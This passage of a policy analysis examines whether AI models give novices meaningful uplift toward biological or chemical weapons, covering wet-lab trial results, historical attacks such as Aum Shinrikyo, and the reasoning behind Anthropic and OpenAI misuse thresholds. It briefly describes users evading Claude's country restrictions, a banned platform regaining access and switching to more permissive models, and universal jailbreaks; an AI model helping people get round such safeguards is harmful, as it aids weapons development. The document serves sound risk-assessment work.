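Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). The numbers of people in the table are calculated from the published success rates.

| Task | Internet only (76 people) | Internet and models (77 people) | Ratio of success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 59 (78%) | 63 (82%) | 1.05 |
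| Growing cells | 42 (55%) | 53 (69%) | 1.25 |
| Assembling DNA | 14 (18%) | 12 (16%) | 0.85 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 9 (12%) | 14 (18%) | 1.54 |
| Measuring RNA | 5 (7%) | 8 (10%) | 1.58 |
| All three core tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) | 0.79 |

With numbers this small, chance matters a lot. If two more people with models had succeeded and two fewer without, the result would have been 6 against 3, and the models would have seemed to double the success rate. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio on the core tasks runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting a novice's chance of success to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

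Hong and colleagues had planned for a much larger effect than they found. They assumed that 19% of participants (about 14 people) would succeed without models and 40% (about 31) would succeed with them. Subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) expected 12% (about 9) and 27% (about 21). Because the actual success rates were low, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

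Whether the result contradicts the forecasters depends on how one measures uplift. They expected a gain of 15 percentage points, which the trial makes very unlikely, since the 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of 9.9 points to a gain of 6.9. But they also expected the success rate to rise to 2.25 times its baseline, and that ratio is still within the interval. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI specifies in its threshold whether the difference or the ratio matters.

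### The estimate from all five tasks

Hong and colleagues later fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks together. The model uses the many successes on the easier tasks to help estimate the effect on the harder ones, and allows for differences in skill between participants. They estimated that access to an LLM multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with a probability of about 85% that access helps at all.

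The best guess is therefore a modest benefit, but there may be none. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing that few people had succeeded, which is a reason to trust it less than the registered measure, but it uses much more of the data.

The estimate of 1.42 applies to one task. For the three core tasks together, the analysis estimates a gain of only 1.32. If a gain of 1.42 applied independently to each of the three tasks, the chance of completing all of them would be 2.9 times as high (1.42³). The estimated gain is smaller than that presumably in part because the same people tended to succeed at several tasks.

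Success also appeared to be concentrated in a few people. In the internet-only group, 14 people assembled the DNA and 9 produced the virus. Five did both, when only one or two would be expected if success at the two tasks were unrelated. Scores on a test of nonverbal reasoning also predicted who would succeed at growing cells. Previous experience in biology did not, although the volunteers' experience varied too little to show much about training. These results fit the idea that the most able members of the tier matter more than a typical member.

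### Progress without completion

The group with models made more partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps, and a larger share of people with models reached each step except the last step of assembling DNA. People with models also succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier on average.

Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 51 of the 64 with models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 40 of the 64 without. This was the clearest difference in success on any task. However, the researchers did not correct for comparing several tasks, which made it more likely that a difference would look significant by chance.

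Helping novices get further without finishing the tasks could count as significant help under Anthropic's wording, but it is weaker evidence under OpenAI's, which requires that the model "enables" novices to create a threat. Some of the people who were ahead might have finished with more time. The sessions totaled 156 hours, about four weeks of full-time work, and participants were not allowed to study for the tasks at home. Anthropic assumed in its 2024 appendix that attackers had up to a year.

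### Other laboratory studies

The earlier laboratory trials were too small to support firm conclusions. In Anthropic's 2024 pilot, eight people did basic tasks, and the model made no visible difference. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a similar pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no wet-lab experience used either the internet alone or the internet and OpenAI's o1, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

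The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has reported more positive results. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), novices in AISI's internal studies "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have an LLM. But AISI did not publish the number of participants, their success rate or the result of any comparison group. Without a comparison, the novices' success does not show uplift, because five people in Hong's trial completed all three core tasks with only the internet.

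AISI also found that people who interacted more with the model during the experiment were more likely to succeed, but Hong and colleagues found no clear link between heavier use and success at growing cells. Even where there is a link, the model may not be the cause, because persistent people may both ask more questions and succeed more often.

In a written task, AISI found that non-experts with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. AISI did not give the actual success rates, but if 20% of people had succeeded without a model, 4.7 times the odds would mean a success rate of 54% with one, which is 2.7 times as high, not 4.7.

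### Novices at a computer

Novices gain the most from AI on work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people on eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours allowed for some. Participants with AI could use several models from 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the study, Claude Opus 4.

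Zhang and colleagues reported that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, but this figure is also an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose roughly three and a half times, from about 5% to just over 17%. The scores were low partly because many questions required people to select every correct statement from a list.

On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices scored 5% without models and 28% with them. Experts who had only the internet scored 22%, though they had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and might have done better with more time. On most of the tests, the best model working alone scored higher than novices who used models, which suggests that the novices often failed to get or accept the best answer available.

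In one long virology task, people without models scored 58% and people with them scored 53%. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the main scientific paper on the method, and they suspect this removed most of the models' advantage, because nobody had to search for the paper. The organisers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to answer, so this result is less reliable than the others. Still, a model plausibly helps much less once a novice has the right document.

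### Why written and practical results differ

The same explanation may apply to Hong's trial. Its tasks used common techniques, which plenty of written instructions and videos online explain. A model that can write a good protocol adds little if a novice can find one on YouTube. It might add more for a rare procedure with little public guidance, although its advice might also be worse there.

A person in a laboratory also has to carry out the procedure, while a written task ends once the answer is good enough. Both groups in Hong's trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may teach some manual and visual skills better than text does. Models can interpret photographs, but 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded one.

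Novices may also struggle to recognise bad advice. For the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials. People with access to models requested materials sooner than people without, but got the right ones at a similar rate. Experts would have caught some of these errors. Experts also write most benchmark questions, using technical terms that a beginner might not know to use.

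A laboratory project can fail at any stage. Most participants in Hong's trial with access to AI models succeeded at growing cells, but few succeeded at the other two core tasks. The trial's registered measure counted only participants who completed all three tasks, whereas a test that averages scores across questions gives credit for each correct answer.

The trial may have underestimated what a determined attacker could do. In a commentary published by METR (2026), one of the trial's co-authors points out that many participants may have been slow to learn how to use the models, and that other companies may later build more useful tools on top of them. Everyone's four-hour lesson in using LLMs may not have been enough.

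In other ways, the trial was easier than a real project. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials from outside, and worked on separate tasks that they never had to combine. These conditions made success more likely in both groups, so they would exaggerate uplift only if models are less useful for the parts the trial left out.

Forecasters also expected danger to rise by a smaller factor than laboratory performance. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

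### Whether the volunteers fit the two phrases

The table compares the people in these studies with those described by Anthropic's "basic technical backgrounds" and OpenAI's "basic relevant technical background". Its verdicts are inferences from the wording.

| Participants | Anthropic's phrase | OpenAI's phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Hong: about half in biological subjects | Unclear for most, who had not finished a degree | In |
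| Hong: about a third in other STEM subjects | Unclear for most, for the same reason | Unclear |
| Hong: the rest, in humanities or other subjects | Mostly out | Mostly out |
| Zhang: 10 people from non-STEM subjects | Out | Out |
| Zhang: 47 people with STEM backgrounds and programming experience | In | Unclear |
| Los Alamos employees with no wet-lab experience | Unclear | Unclear |
| Participants in the Anthropic pilot and AISI studies | Unclear | Unclear |

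A typical participant in Hong's trial resembled the second-year biology student in the earlier classification table. Only 22 of the 153 had a bachelor's or master's degree, although most of the others were studying for one. Anthropic would probably still count the science students as people with basic technical backgrounds.

The trial covered the lower part of the tier better than the upper part. Hong and colleagues excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. That rule would exclude many biology graduates and some laboratory technicians, who fit both phrases and might make better use of a model's advice. But the volunteers were probably more able than average, since those who took the reasoning test scored about 115, against a population average of 100.

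In Zhang's study, the ten people from non-STEM subjects did the multiple-choice and short written tests, while the programmers did the long tasks. The virology scores therefore come from people who studied subjects such as English and philosophy, and who fall below both companies' tiers. These scores show that a model can greatly improve written answers even for people with very little relevant training, but not that the same people could do the work in a laboratory.

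The participants in the Los Alamos pilot (2025) were a varied group of employees at a national laboratory. Some may have had years of training in another science, so they would be novices in biology but have more than a "basic" technical background.

### No published trial with 2026 models

No published wet-lab trial with novices appears to have used a model released in 2026. The September review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) still describes the evidence for uplift in laboratory tasks as mixed, and lists limited practical skill as a significant barrier for non-experts. The laboratory evidence is therefore more than a year older than the models that developers treat as having reached the novice tier, such as Claude Mythos 5.1 and GPT-Rosalind-6.

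This is partly because these trials are slow. Hong's trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to METR, and developers released four new frontier models while it ran. Its co-author recommends repeating such studies about every six months, with several models in each, and using the results to check the faster written tests. He considers skilled staff harder to find than money.

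A repeat with current models could find a much larger effect, particularly if the models make fewer mistakes on the DNA task, which so many participants failed. It would need more participants, more time or easier tasks to detect a moderate effect. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, proposes extending the method to people at other skill levels, such as PhD students, and to other practical skills, such as chemical synthesis. All the laboratory trials described here concerned biology, so they provide no direct evidence about whether a model could help a novice make a chemical weapon.

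## Attackers on record and the training they had

Four well-known attacks give some idea of how much training people have needed in practice. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had trained scientists among its leaders. The person suspected of sending the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States had worked with anthrax for years. The Rajneeshees, a religious commune in Oregon, relied on a nurse but caused only food poisoning. The Norwegian attacker of 2011 had no scientific training, and he built a bomb rather than a chemical or biological weapon. No one in these cases who clearly had only a basic technical background made a weapon that the two thresholds would cover.

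### Aum Shinrikyo

Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, calls Aum's biological weapons programme the most extensive non-state one yet discovered. The head of the programme had a first degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had gone on to doctoral studies in virology. Another senior member was a medical doctor. The cult had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. Between 1990 and 1993, it tried several times to spread two biological agents in and around Tokyo. As far as anyone can tell, the agents harmed nobody, including members who accidentally exposed themselves.

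Aum did far more damage with chemistry. Its chief scientist had a master's degree in organic chemistry, and the group eventually produced the nerve agent sarin. Its sarin attacks in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 20 people in all, according to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Olson (1999) reports that the Tokyo attack killed 12 people and injured just under 3,800, of whom nearly 1,000 needed hospital treatment.

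The biological and chemical programmes had the same leader and funding, so their different results may reflect differences between the two sciences. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary whose team interviewed former members, said that biology requires "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria", whereas appropriately trained people can follow a recipe for a chemical weapon. He noted that the head of biology was a virologist, not a bacteriologist. Even a scientist with years of training can lack the practical skill needed in a neighbouring field.

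But Aum had problems besides a lack of skill. Its leaders exaggerated the progress of their projects to please the cult's founder, Shoko Asahara, and fear of the police made them shut down the work several times. They also went ahead with large-scale production without evidence that they had a dangerous agent. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of Danzig's study, thinks that this bungling contributed as much to the failure as the difficulty of the science did. Asahara instead concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

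### The Rajneeshees

In 1984, leading members of the Rajneeshee commune contaminated food at restaurants in The Dalles, Oregon. They hoped to keep local voters at home so that their candidates could win a county election. Health officials counted 751 people who fell ill, and nobody died. Ma Anand Puja, the nurse who directed the work, ran the commune's medical services, which included a clinical laboratory with its own technician. The commune was wealthy, but the plot needed little money and took only months.

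A nurse and a laboratory technician probably both belong to the novice tier, so the Rajneeshee case is the only one of the four in which people from that tier carried out a biological attack. They did it using skills close to those of their ordinary jobs. But an agent that gives people a few days of food poisoning doesn't have the "serious potential for catastrophic damages" that Anthropic's threshold requires. The attack also fell far short of the thousands of deaths or grave injuries in OpenAI's framework.

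### The 2001 anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, somebody mailed letters containing anthrax to journalists and members of the US Congress. The letters infected 22 people, five of whom died. Investigators eventually blamed Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's medical research institute for infectious diseases, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Amerithrax Case*. US Attorney Jeffrey Taylor (2008) described him as a long-time anthrax researcher.

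Ivins had a professional's laboratory and presumably needed almost no money of his own. Investigators pointed to his unusually long evenings there in the weeks before the letters, which suggests that the work took weeks rather than years. The Justice Department closed the case in February 2010 and concluded that he had acted alone. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. closes case on anthrax letters* reported that he had died in July 2008, in an apparent suicide, before prosecutors could charge him. No court has therefore tested the evidence against him.

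If the finding is right, someone far above the novice tier carried out the deadliest biological attack of the four. Ivins would probably have learned little from a language model.

### The Norwegian attacker

Anders Behring Breivik killed 77 people on 22 July 2011, eight of them with a car bomb in Oslo and the rest by shooting. He had worked in telemarketing and customer service and had run a series of small companies, according to Famous Trials' *Defense Plea in the Anders Breivik Trial* (2012). Times Higher Education (2015), reviewing a study by two researchers from the Norwegian Police University College, wrote that he had "no previous knowledge" of explosives.

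Breivik paid for the attack with savings and credit cards. The Combating Terrorism Center's *A Pre-Trial Profile of Anders Behring Breivik* reports that he moved his equipment to a rented farm on 7 May 2011, eleven weeks before the attack. The Center also reports that he claimed in court to have collected more than 600 manuals from the internet. He was therefore a complete beginner who taught himself, though not in biology, and neither threshold covers the weapon he used.

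The table applies the two companies' phrases to the people in these cases, again by inference from the wording.

| Person | Anthropic: "basic technical backgrounds" | OpenAI: "basic relevant technical background" |
|---|---|---|
| Aum's head of biology | Probably out (too much training) | Probably out (too much training) |
| Aum's chief scientist, a chemist | Unclear | Unclear |
| The Rajneeshee nurse | Probably in | In |
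| Bruce Ivins | Out (too much training) | Out (too much training) |
| Anders Behring Breivik | Out (too little training) | Out (too little training) |

If a group is judged by its best-trained member, Aum was above the tier. In funding and, to some extent, training, it was closer to the well-resourced team in Anthropic's CB-2 than to the graduate in CB-1.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Many scholars think that biological attacks are rare because they require tacit knowledge, and that people mostly acquire this knowledge by working alongside someone who already has it. Zhang and colleagues call specialised expertise and tacit knowledge one of the most important historical barriers to biological weapons, citing Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's 2014 study of past weapons programmes. Her work deals largely with state programmes, which often struggled to pass skills from one team to another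 even though they had money and trained scientists. A lone graduate should find it even harder to acquire those skills.

Brent and McKelvey think that safety assessments put too much trust in this barrier. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, explains that they first define tacit knowledge as whatever a technical project requires that people cannot easily put into words, so it stops being tacit once somebody does. They then divide the supposed barrier into separate capabilities, such as obtaining materials and performing procedures, which they call the "elements of success", and argue that a model can give guidance on each.

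They tested the idea in conversations with three models from 2024: Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They concluded that all three gave accurate guidance on recreating a known virus, but no novice followed the guidance in a laboratory. Brent is a molecular biologist, so he could ask good questions and recognise a good answer. A beginner may not be able to do this. The conversations are evidence that much of the necessary knowledge can be written down, but not that a beginner could use it.

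Brent and McKelvey's definition of tacit knowledge makes part of the argument true automatically. A driving instructor can describe how to release a clutch, and the learner will still stall the car for a week. Under their definition, this knowledge is no longer tacit, but the learner still needs practice. A capability threshold should account for how much practice a novice still needs after a model has explained everything it can, and how much damage the novice's mistakes do in the meantime.

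### What the cases add

Brent and McKelvey's main historical example is Breivik. In a preprint of their paper, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* (2025), they referred to "cases" of people without formal expertise who had carried out complex technical tasks, but the summary of the final version mentions only Breivik. They claim that his chemical work was considerably more complex than the laboratory work needed to handle animal viruses.

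Even if that's true, the number and difficulty of the steps may matter less than how easily a beginner can tell that something has gone wrong. Cells can die or become contaminated and still look normal to an untrained person. Danzig's comparison between chemistry and biology suggests that success in one is weak evidence about the other.

Breivik's notes give some support to both sides. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity*, the notes show that he needed more than written instructions, because he had to choose between alternatives and repeatedly solve unexpected problems. This is what the traditional view predicts. But he acquired the missing skill without a teacher, then wrote down what he had learned for others to use. His lack of tacit knowledge seems to have slowed him and made the work harder, but not to have stopped him.

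Nobody knows how exceptional Breivik was, because people who try to make a weapon at home and give up usually leave no public record. His manifesto also advocated biological weapons, including anthrax, but Bleek found no evidence that he had obtained anthrax or could produce it. He may never have seriously tried, so this is only weak evidence that his skills would not have carried over to biological weapons.

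Aum fits the traditional view better. Its head of biology started with far more training than a novice, had millions of dollars in funding and still failed for years. Brent and McKelvey could reply that Aum worked in the early 1990s, without access to AI models, and that good advice could have prevented some of its mistakes. For example, checking that a product works before making more of it takes no hands-on skill. That reply is plausible, but Aum would also have had to follow the advice, and its leaders did not usually report bad news.

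The two remaining cases fit the traditional view fairly well, because Ivins and the Rajneeshee nurse both used skills they already had from their jobs. The four cases suggest that tacit knowledge has been a serious obstacle in biology and a smaller one in chemistry for people with the right degree. In none of them did an untrained person make a biological weapon that could kill thousands.

All four attacks also happened before ChatGPT, so they show what people could do without a model but not how much one would have helped. More recent evidence on how much models help is mixed. Novices with models did much better on written tasks, but those in the trial by Hong and colleagues did no better on the main laboratory tasks.

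### The scientists in Anthropic's threat report

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* provided the first detailed public evidence from an AI company about people using its models for potentially dangerous biology. It describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. All of the scientists got around Anthropic's restrictions on the countries where people may use its models.

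| Research | What Anthropic disclosed about the people | What the biology safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| Making a mosquito-borne virus more harmful | Users of a platform for dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists | Blocked the original requests |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | A researcher in a "credible institutional context" | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
| How a family of poxviruses evades the immune system | A reseller's customer, writing a grant application for a state-associated laboratory | Did not block the work |
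| Designing molecules based on animal venoms | A researcher in a state-supported programme | Largely let the work proceed |
| Redesigning toxins by computer | A researcher in a national research programme | Largely let the work proceed |

Anthropic calls the people involved "working scientists" but withholds their names, institutions and countries, partly because exposure could harm them, so outsiders cannot check their degrees or laboratory experience. The virologists in the first case are probably well above the novice tier. Anthropic describes only computer work by the last two researchers, who may be experts in protein design with little laboratory experience. If so, they could be novices at making the molecules they designed, but the published account does not include enough detail to tell.

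Their intent is even less clear. Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm, because the same research can lead to a vaccine, a painkiller or a weapon. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz reports that Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, said of the first case that Anthropic did not know whether the research was "meant to be weaponised". Andrew Weber, a former US defence official who reviewed the findings before publication, called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers", which is more definite than Anthropic's evidence supports.

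Some of the scientists may not know the purpose of their work. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, a Soviet programme that employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive science.

Anthropic wrote that tests of its models "provide evidence of capability", and contrasted them with evidence of real use. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* mistakenly applied the phrase to the five cases. The cases mostly show who wanted Claude's help, which ranged from editing and data analysis to drafting a complete grant application in about an hour.

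### Why the absence of novices proves little

None of the five cases involved a beginner and a known weapon, the combination that CB-1 and High address. This doesn't show that beginners are harmless or aren't trying, because Anthropic chose the cases for being notable and new, and says they are not typical of misuse. A clumsy request for a well-known weapon might not have met either criterion.

Anthropic's detection methods may also be more likely to find scientists than other users. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says It Blocked State-Linked Scientists From Using Claude For Bioweapons Research* reports that in every case the company suspected a link to a government or military in a restricted country, or deliberate concealment of location and identity. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most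 of them ordinary civilian science. Such a search will mainly find professional researchers, and would miss a chemistry graduate with a normal account in a country where Claude is available.

In another respect, novices should be easier to catch. Anthropic observes that people who openly state a wish to do harm are often not very sophisticated, while skilled users can present dangerous work as legitimate research. If many novices had openly asked for help doing harm, the company would probably have noticed some of them. But it might have blocked the requests and banned the accounts without publishing a case study.

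The safeguards may have stopped novices before there was much to investigate. Anthropic built its biology classifier to keep novices from getting information about known weapons with potentially catastrophic impact. Anthropic says the toxin and venom research passed largely unhindered because it fell outside that purpose. A beginner who meets a refusal may give up or turn to another company's model. The operator of the platform in the first case was able to regain access within days of a ban, and it used more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse.

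Five cases would also be too few to rule out a large share of novices, even if Anthropic had chosen them at random. If novices were responsible for a third of all serious misuse cases in biology, the chance that five random cases would include none of them would be about 13% ((2/3)⁵). If their share were 45%, the chance would still be about 5%.

By contrast, in the same publication Anthropic describes individuals who ran cyberattack campaigns against many victims. It says these campaigns would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. The difference may arise because physical work still holds novices back in biology, or because Anthropic's biology safeguards turn novices away sooner than its cyber safeguards do. Five published cases are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

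## Why the first misuse threshold is set at this tier

Anthropic and OpenAI both set their first misuse threshold at people with modest training, although no well-known attack is a clear example of such people making a weapon the thresholds cover. The companies' stated reasons concern how many people could carry out an attack and how often attacks might happen.

The first misuse threshold is the lowest level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards. A model may be useful to an attacker before it reaches that level, and more capable models may pose worse dangers. When Anthropic set this threshold in 2024, every Claude model already had the lighter ASL-2 safeguards. These included training against harmful behaviour, automated detection of misuse, and rewards for people who reported jailbreaks that work on any request. OpenAI's first such level is High, because the Medium level in its 2023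 Preparedness Framework (Beta) required no new safeguards.

### The stated reasons

Anthropic's reasons in 2024 were that helping people with basic technical backgrounds could greatly increase the number of actors able to cause this kind of damage, and that there was "no clear reason to expect an offsetting improvement in defensive capabilities".

Only the number of actors is a reason to choose this tier, because weak defences would matter just as much if the model were helping a virologist. Weak defences do help explain why Anthropic set a firm threshold for weapons but put cyberattacks on a list for further study. It thought stronger safeguards against cyberattacks might prove unnecessary, for example because defenders could use the same abilities. A model that finds a flaw in a program can also help the owner fix it the same day, whereas instructions for making a known weapon do much less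 to help hospitals treat the victims.

OpenAI says it is concerned that at High, terror attacks with known threats will become more likely and more frequent. High is therefore mainly about how often attacks happen, while Critical is about how bad a single attack could be. OpenAI also makes a point about defence similar to Anthropic's, because it tracks a risk only if the harm would be immediate or could not feasibly be remedied. Like Anthropic's, this point applies whoever the attacker is.

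In a footnote, OpenAI partly answers the objection that there is no good historical example of a novice attack. It says past experience is an important source of information about existing risks, but new risks may require significant safeguards against harms "that have never been realized". That seems right for a danger that depends on a new technology.

Neither policy estimates how many people are in the tier or how many of them would try to make a weapon. Anthropic says it chose its priorities using commissioned research, input from experts and forecasters, and discussions with other companies, but the 2024 policy does not include the findings. The corresponding row of version 3.4 gives no reason.

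### Reasons that others infer

Another reason is that skilled attackers may not need the model. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the risk report Anthropic published that August, Anthropic presumes that AI won't make much difference to well-resourced attackers who want a known weapon, because they could already make one.

He mostly rejects this distinction. A group that could do the work anyway may still benefit if the work becomes much easier, and he thinks the argument partly follows from how one defines "well-resourced". The objection has some merit. Suppose a trained team would succeed in two years without a model and in three months with one. Its chance of success is the same either way, but some teams that would never start a two-year project might start a three-month one. Comparing success rates would miss those extra attempts.

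Safeguards aimed at novices probably also interfere less with legitimate research, although neither company cites this as a reason for choosing this tier. Much of what a novice lacks is already familiar to a working biologist, so a filter that withholds it from everyone does fairly little harm to research. Help that would be useful to an expert attacker is much harder to separate from help that is useful to any expert. Anthropic described the measures it applied to Claude Opus 4 as "narrowly focused" on certain tasks related to CBRN weapons. When it later became worried about skilled users too, it had to restrict a wide range of ordinary-looking biology questions. Setting the first threshold at the expert tier would have required such broad restrictions much earlier.

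### The headcount argument

The argument from numbers is easiest to test with an invented example. Suppose that the world has 50,000 experts and 50 million people with basic training, and that one in a million of each group tries to make and use a known weapon in a given year. Experts then make 0.05 attempts a year, or one every 20 years, and people with basic training make 50 a year. The danger that a model adds is:

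extra successes per year = attempts per year × (success rate with the model − success rate without it)

The table applies this to the experts and to two different assumptions about how much the model helps everyone else.

| Group | Attempts a year | Success without the model | Success with the model | Extra expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.05 | 10% | 20% | 0.005 |
| People with basic training, if the model helps a lot | 50 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 0.225 |
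| People with basic training, if it helps a little | 50 | 0.005% | 0.01% | 0.0025 |

If the model helps a lot, people with basic training add 45 times as many successful attacks as experts do. They add about one every four and a half years, compared with one every 200 years for experts, even though 199 of every 200 attempts by people with basic training still fail.

If the model helps only a little, the ranking reverses, and people with basic training add half as many successes as experts. In this case, the model doubles both groups' success rates, so a company that looked only at ratios would see no difference between them. The added danger depends on each group's size and its gain in percentage points. People with basic training outnumber experts by 1,000 to 1, so a gain of 0.01 percentage points for them adds as much danger as a gain of 10 points for experts.

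The example also shows why the historical record is weak evidence against the argument. Without a model, people with basic training would have a success rate of 0.05% and succeed about once every 40 years, so a few decades with no such attack would be unsurprising. With the model, they would succeed about once every four years.

The calculation treats all successful attacks as equally harmful. If the model helps novices a lot, experts would add as much harm as novices only if each expert attack did 45 times as much damage. That seems unlikely when both groups are making the same known weapon, but it is quite possible if the experts could make something new that spreads like a pandemic. This is a good reason to have a separate threshold for novel weapons, even if few people could make them.

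### How well the assumptions hold up

The argument depends on when experts start to benefit, how many people in each group would try, and how much novices really gain.

Experts may benefit from models too weak to help novices, because they can use partial answers, notice errors and ask the next question in the right terms. OpenAI's 2023 levels followed this order, placing help for experts below help for novices. Models might therefore help trained microbiologists for a year or more before reaching the novice threshold. In the invented example, such a year would add only 0.005 expected attacks, which is a reasonable defence of the threshold as long as experts are as few and as unwilling to attack as the example assumes.

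Anthropic's account of its own models suggests a different order. The Western Journal's *Anthropic Says It Stopped Foreign 'Bad Actors' from Using Claude AI* (2026) quotes the company's September 2026 threat report, in which Anthropic said that two 2025 models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, "were well below the threshold where they could meaningfully assist a sophisticated user" in dangerous biological research. Anthropic therefore aimed those models' safeguards mostly at novices trying to recreate known weapons. It says it can no longer give the same assurance about today's models, and it has put stronger restrictions on newer ones such as Claude Fable 5.

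On this account, novices became a concern before sophisticated users did, but the two concerns involve different tasks. Dangerous research at the level of a sophisticated user may be much harder than recreating a known weapon, so the 2025 models could have helped a trained microbiologist recreate one even if they were little use for that research. Anthropic's statement doesn't rule this out, and neither company has a threshold for this kind of help.

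The example assumes that one person in a million in each group makes an attempt, but intent may differ by tier. If experts were 45 times as likely to try, they would add as much danger as people with basic training, even when the model helps the latter a lot. Experts may be less likely to try because they have careers to lose and colleagues who might notice something odd, or more likely because they have access to laboratories and people who already have the means may be more likely to consider using them. The suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters was an expert. Anthropic's September 2026 cases involved working scientists, but did not establish that any of them meant harm. These cases are too few to estimate a rate for either group.

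Intent may also depend on what people think they can do. Someone who knows that a project is hopeless has no reason to start it, so a model that makes it seem achievable could increase the number of attempts as well as the success rate. If attempts by people with basic training doubled from 50 to 100 a year and their success rate rose to 0.5%, there would be 0.475 more successes a year, more than twice the figure in the table. However, these people might overestimate the model and fail at the same rate as before.

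thezvi makes a related point in the other direction. Very few people want to carry out such an attack, the barriers are high, and people often don't do things that they could do. He therefore expects that nobody will attack until well after models have made it possible for some of the people who want to. If he is right, a quiet year or two after a model reaches the threshold would be poor evidence that the threshold was set too low.

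Novices may still fail at the lab work. If practical skill is the main obstacle, the row in which the model helps only a little may be realistic. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues fits that view, since it found no increase in the number of novices who completed its core tasks. However, Brent and McKelvey dispute that practical skill is such a strong barrier, and newer models may do better than those in the trial.

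The headcount argument requires a gain far too small for the trial by Hong and colleagues to detect reliably. A trial would need about 2,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.05% to 0.5%, and theirs had 153 in total. Their null result is compatible both with no gain and with a gain that makes novices the larger danger.

thezvi is not very worried by the 1.42-fold improvement that the same trial estimated for a single task. He worries more about a tenfold acceleration, or about people who become able to do something that was previously out of reach. Even a 1.42-fold improvement could matter in the invented example, however. If it applied to a whole project and the starting rate was 0.05%, people with basic training would add about 0.01 successes a year, twice as many as the experts. From a starting rate of 0.005%, they would add only 0.001.

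Nobody knows which starting rate is closer to the truth, or whether either is close. The headcount argument therefore doesn't show that novices are the greater danger. It is still a good reason for caution about this tier, because a very small gain for each of so many people could outweigh a large gain for a few.

### Which attackers the safeguards must stop

The choice of tier also determines how strong the safeguards must be. The safeguards Anthropic recommends in version 3.4 must stop individuals and small teams at this threshold, and well-resourced attackers at the next one. At this threshold, jailbreaks must be hard to use "reliably, sustainably", so a single successful jailbreak does not necessarily mean the safeguards have failed.

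Both standards are recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's own plans for the two thresholds differ less than the standards do. For novel weapons, it plans protections at least as strong as its ASL-3 protections, applied to a wider set of uses.

The 2024 rules against theft linked tier to attacker most explicitly. Anthropic (2024) required ASL-3 security to stop most non-state thieves, its own employees, and state-sponsored programmes that used broad techniques against many targets. The requirement did not cover states that specifically targeted Anthropic, or the few non-state groups with similar resources. Anthropic expected further tests to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase the excluded attackers' ability to do harm.

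This reasoning assumes that whoever steals a model is also the one who uses it. A state with its own weapons scientists may gain little from Claude, but it could pass a stolen copy to a group that would gain a lot, or let the copy leak. thezvi objects that Anthropic's security is still only at the ASL-3 level, which isn't meant to stop states, and thinks the theft of the company's strongest internal model would be "extremely bad".

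The filters also reflect the tier. In its ASL-3 plan, Anthropic is most worried about "universal" jailbreaks, which get accurate and detailed answers to most questions in a field. This fits protections designed mainly to stop people who need sustained guidance. thezvi agrees with Anthropic that sustained conversations probably carry more risk than single ones, but thinks a single one could remove the one obstacle stopping an attacker. Such an attacker is more likely to be a trained scientist than a beginner.

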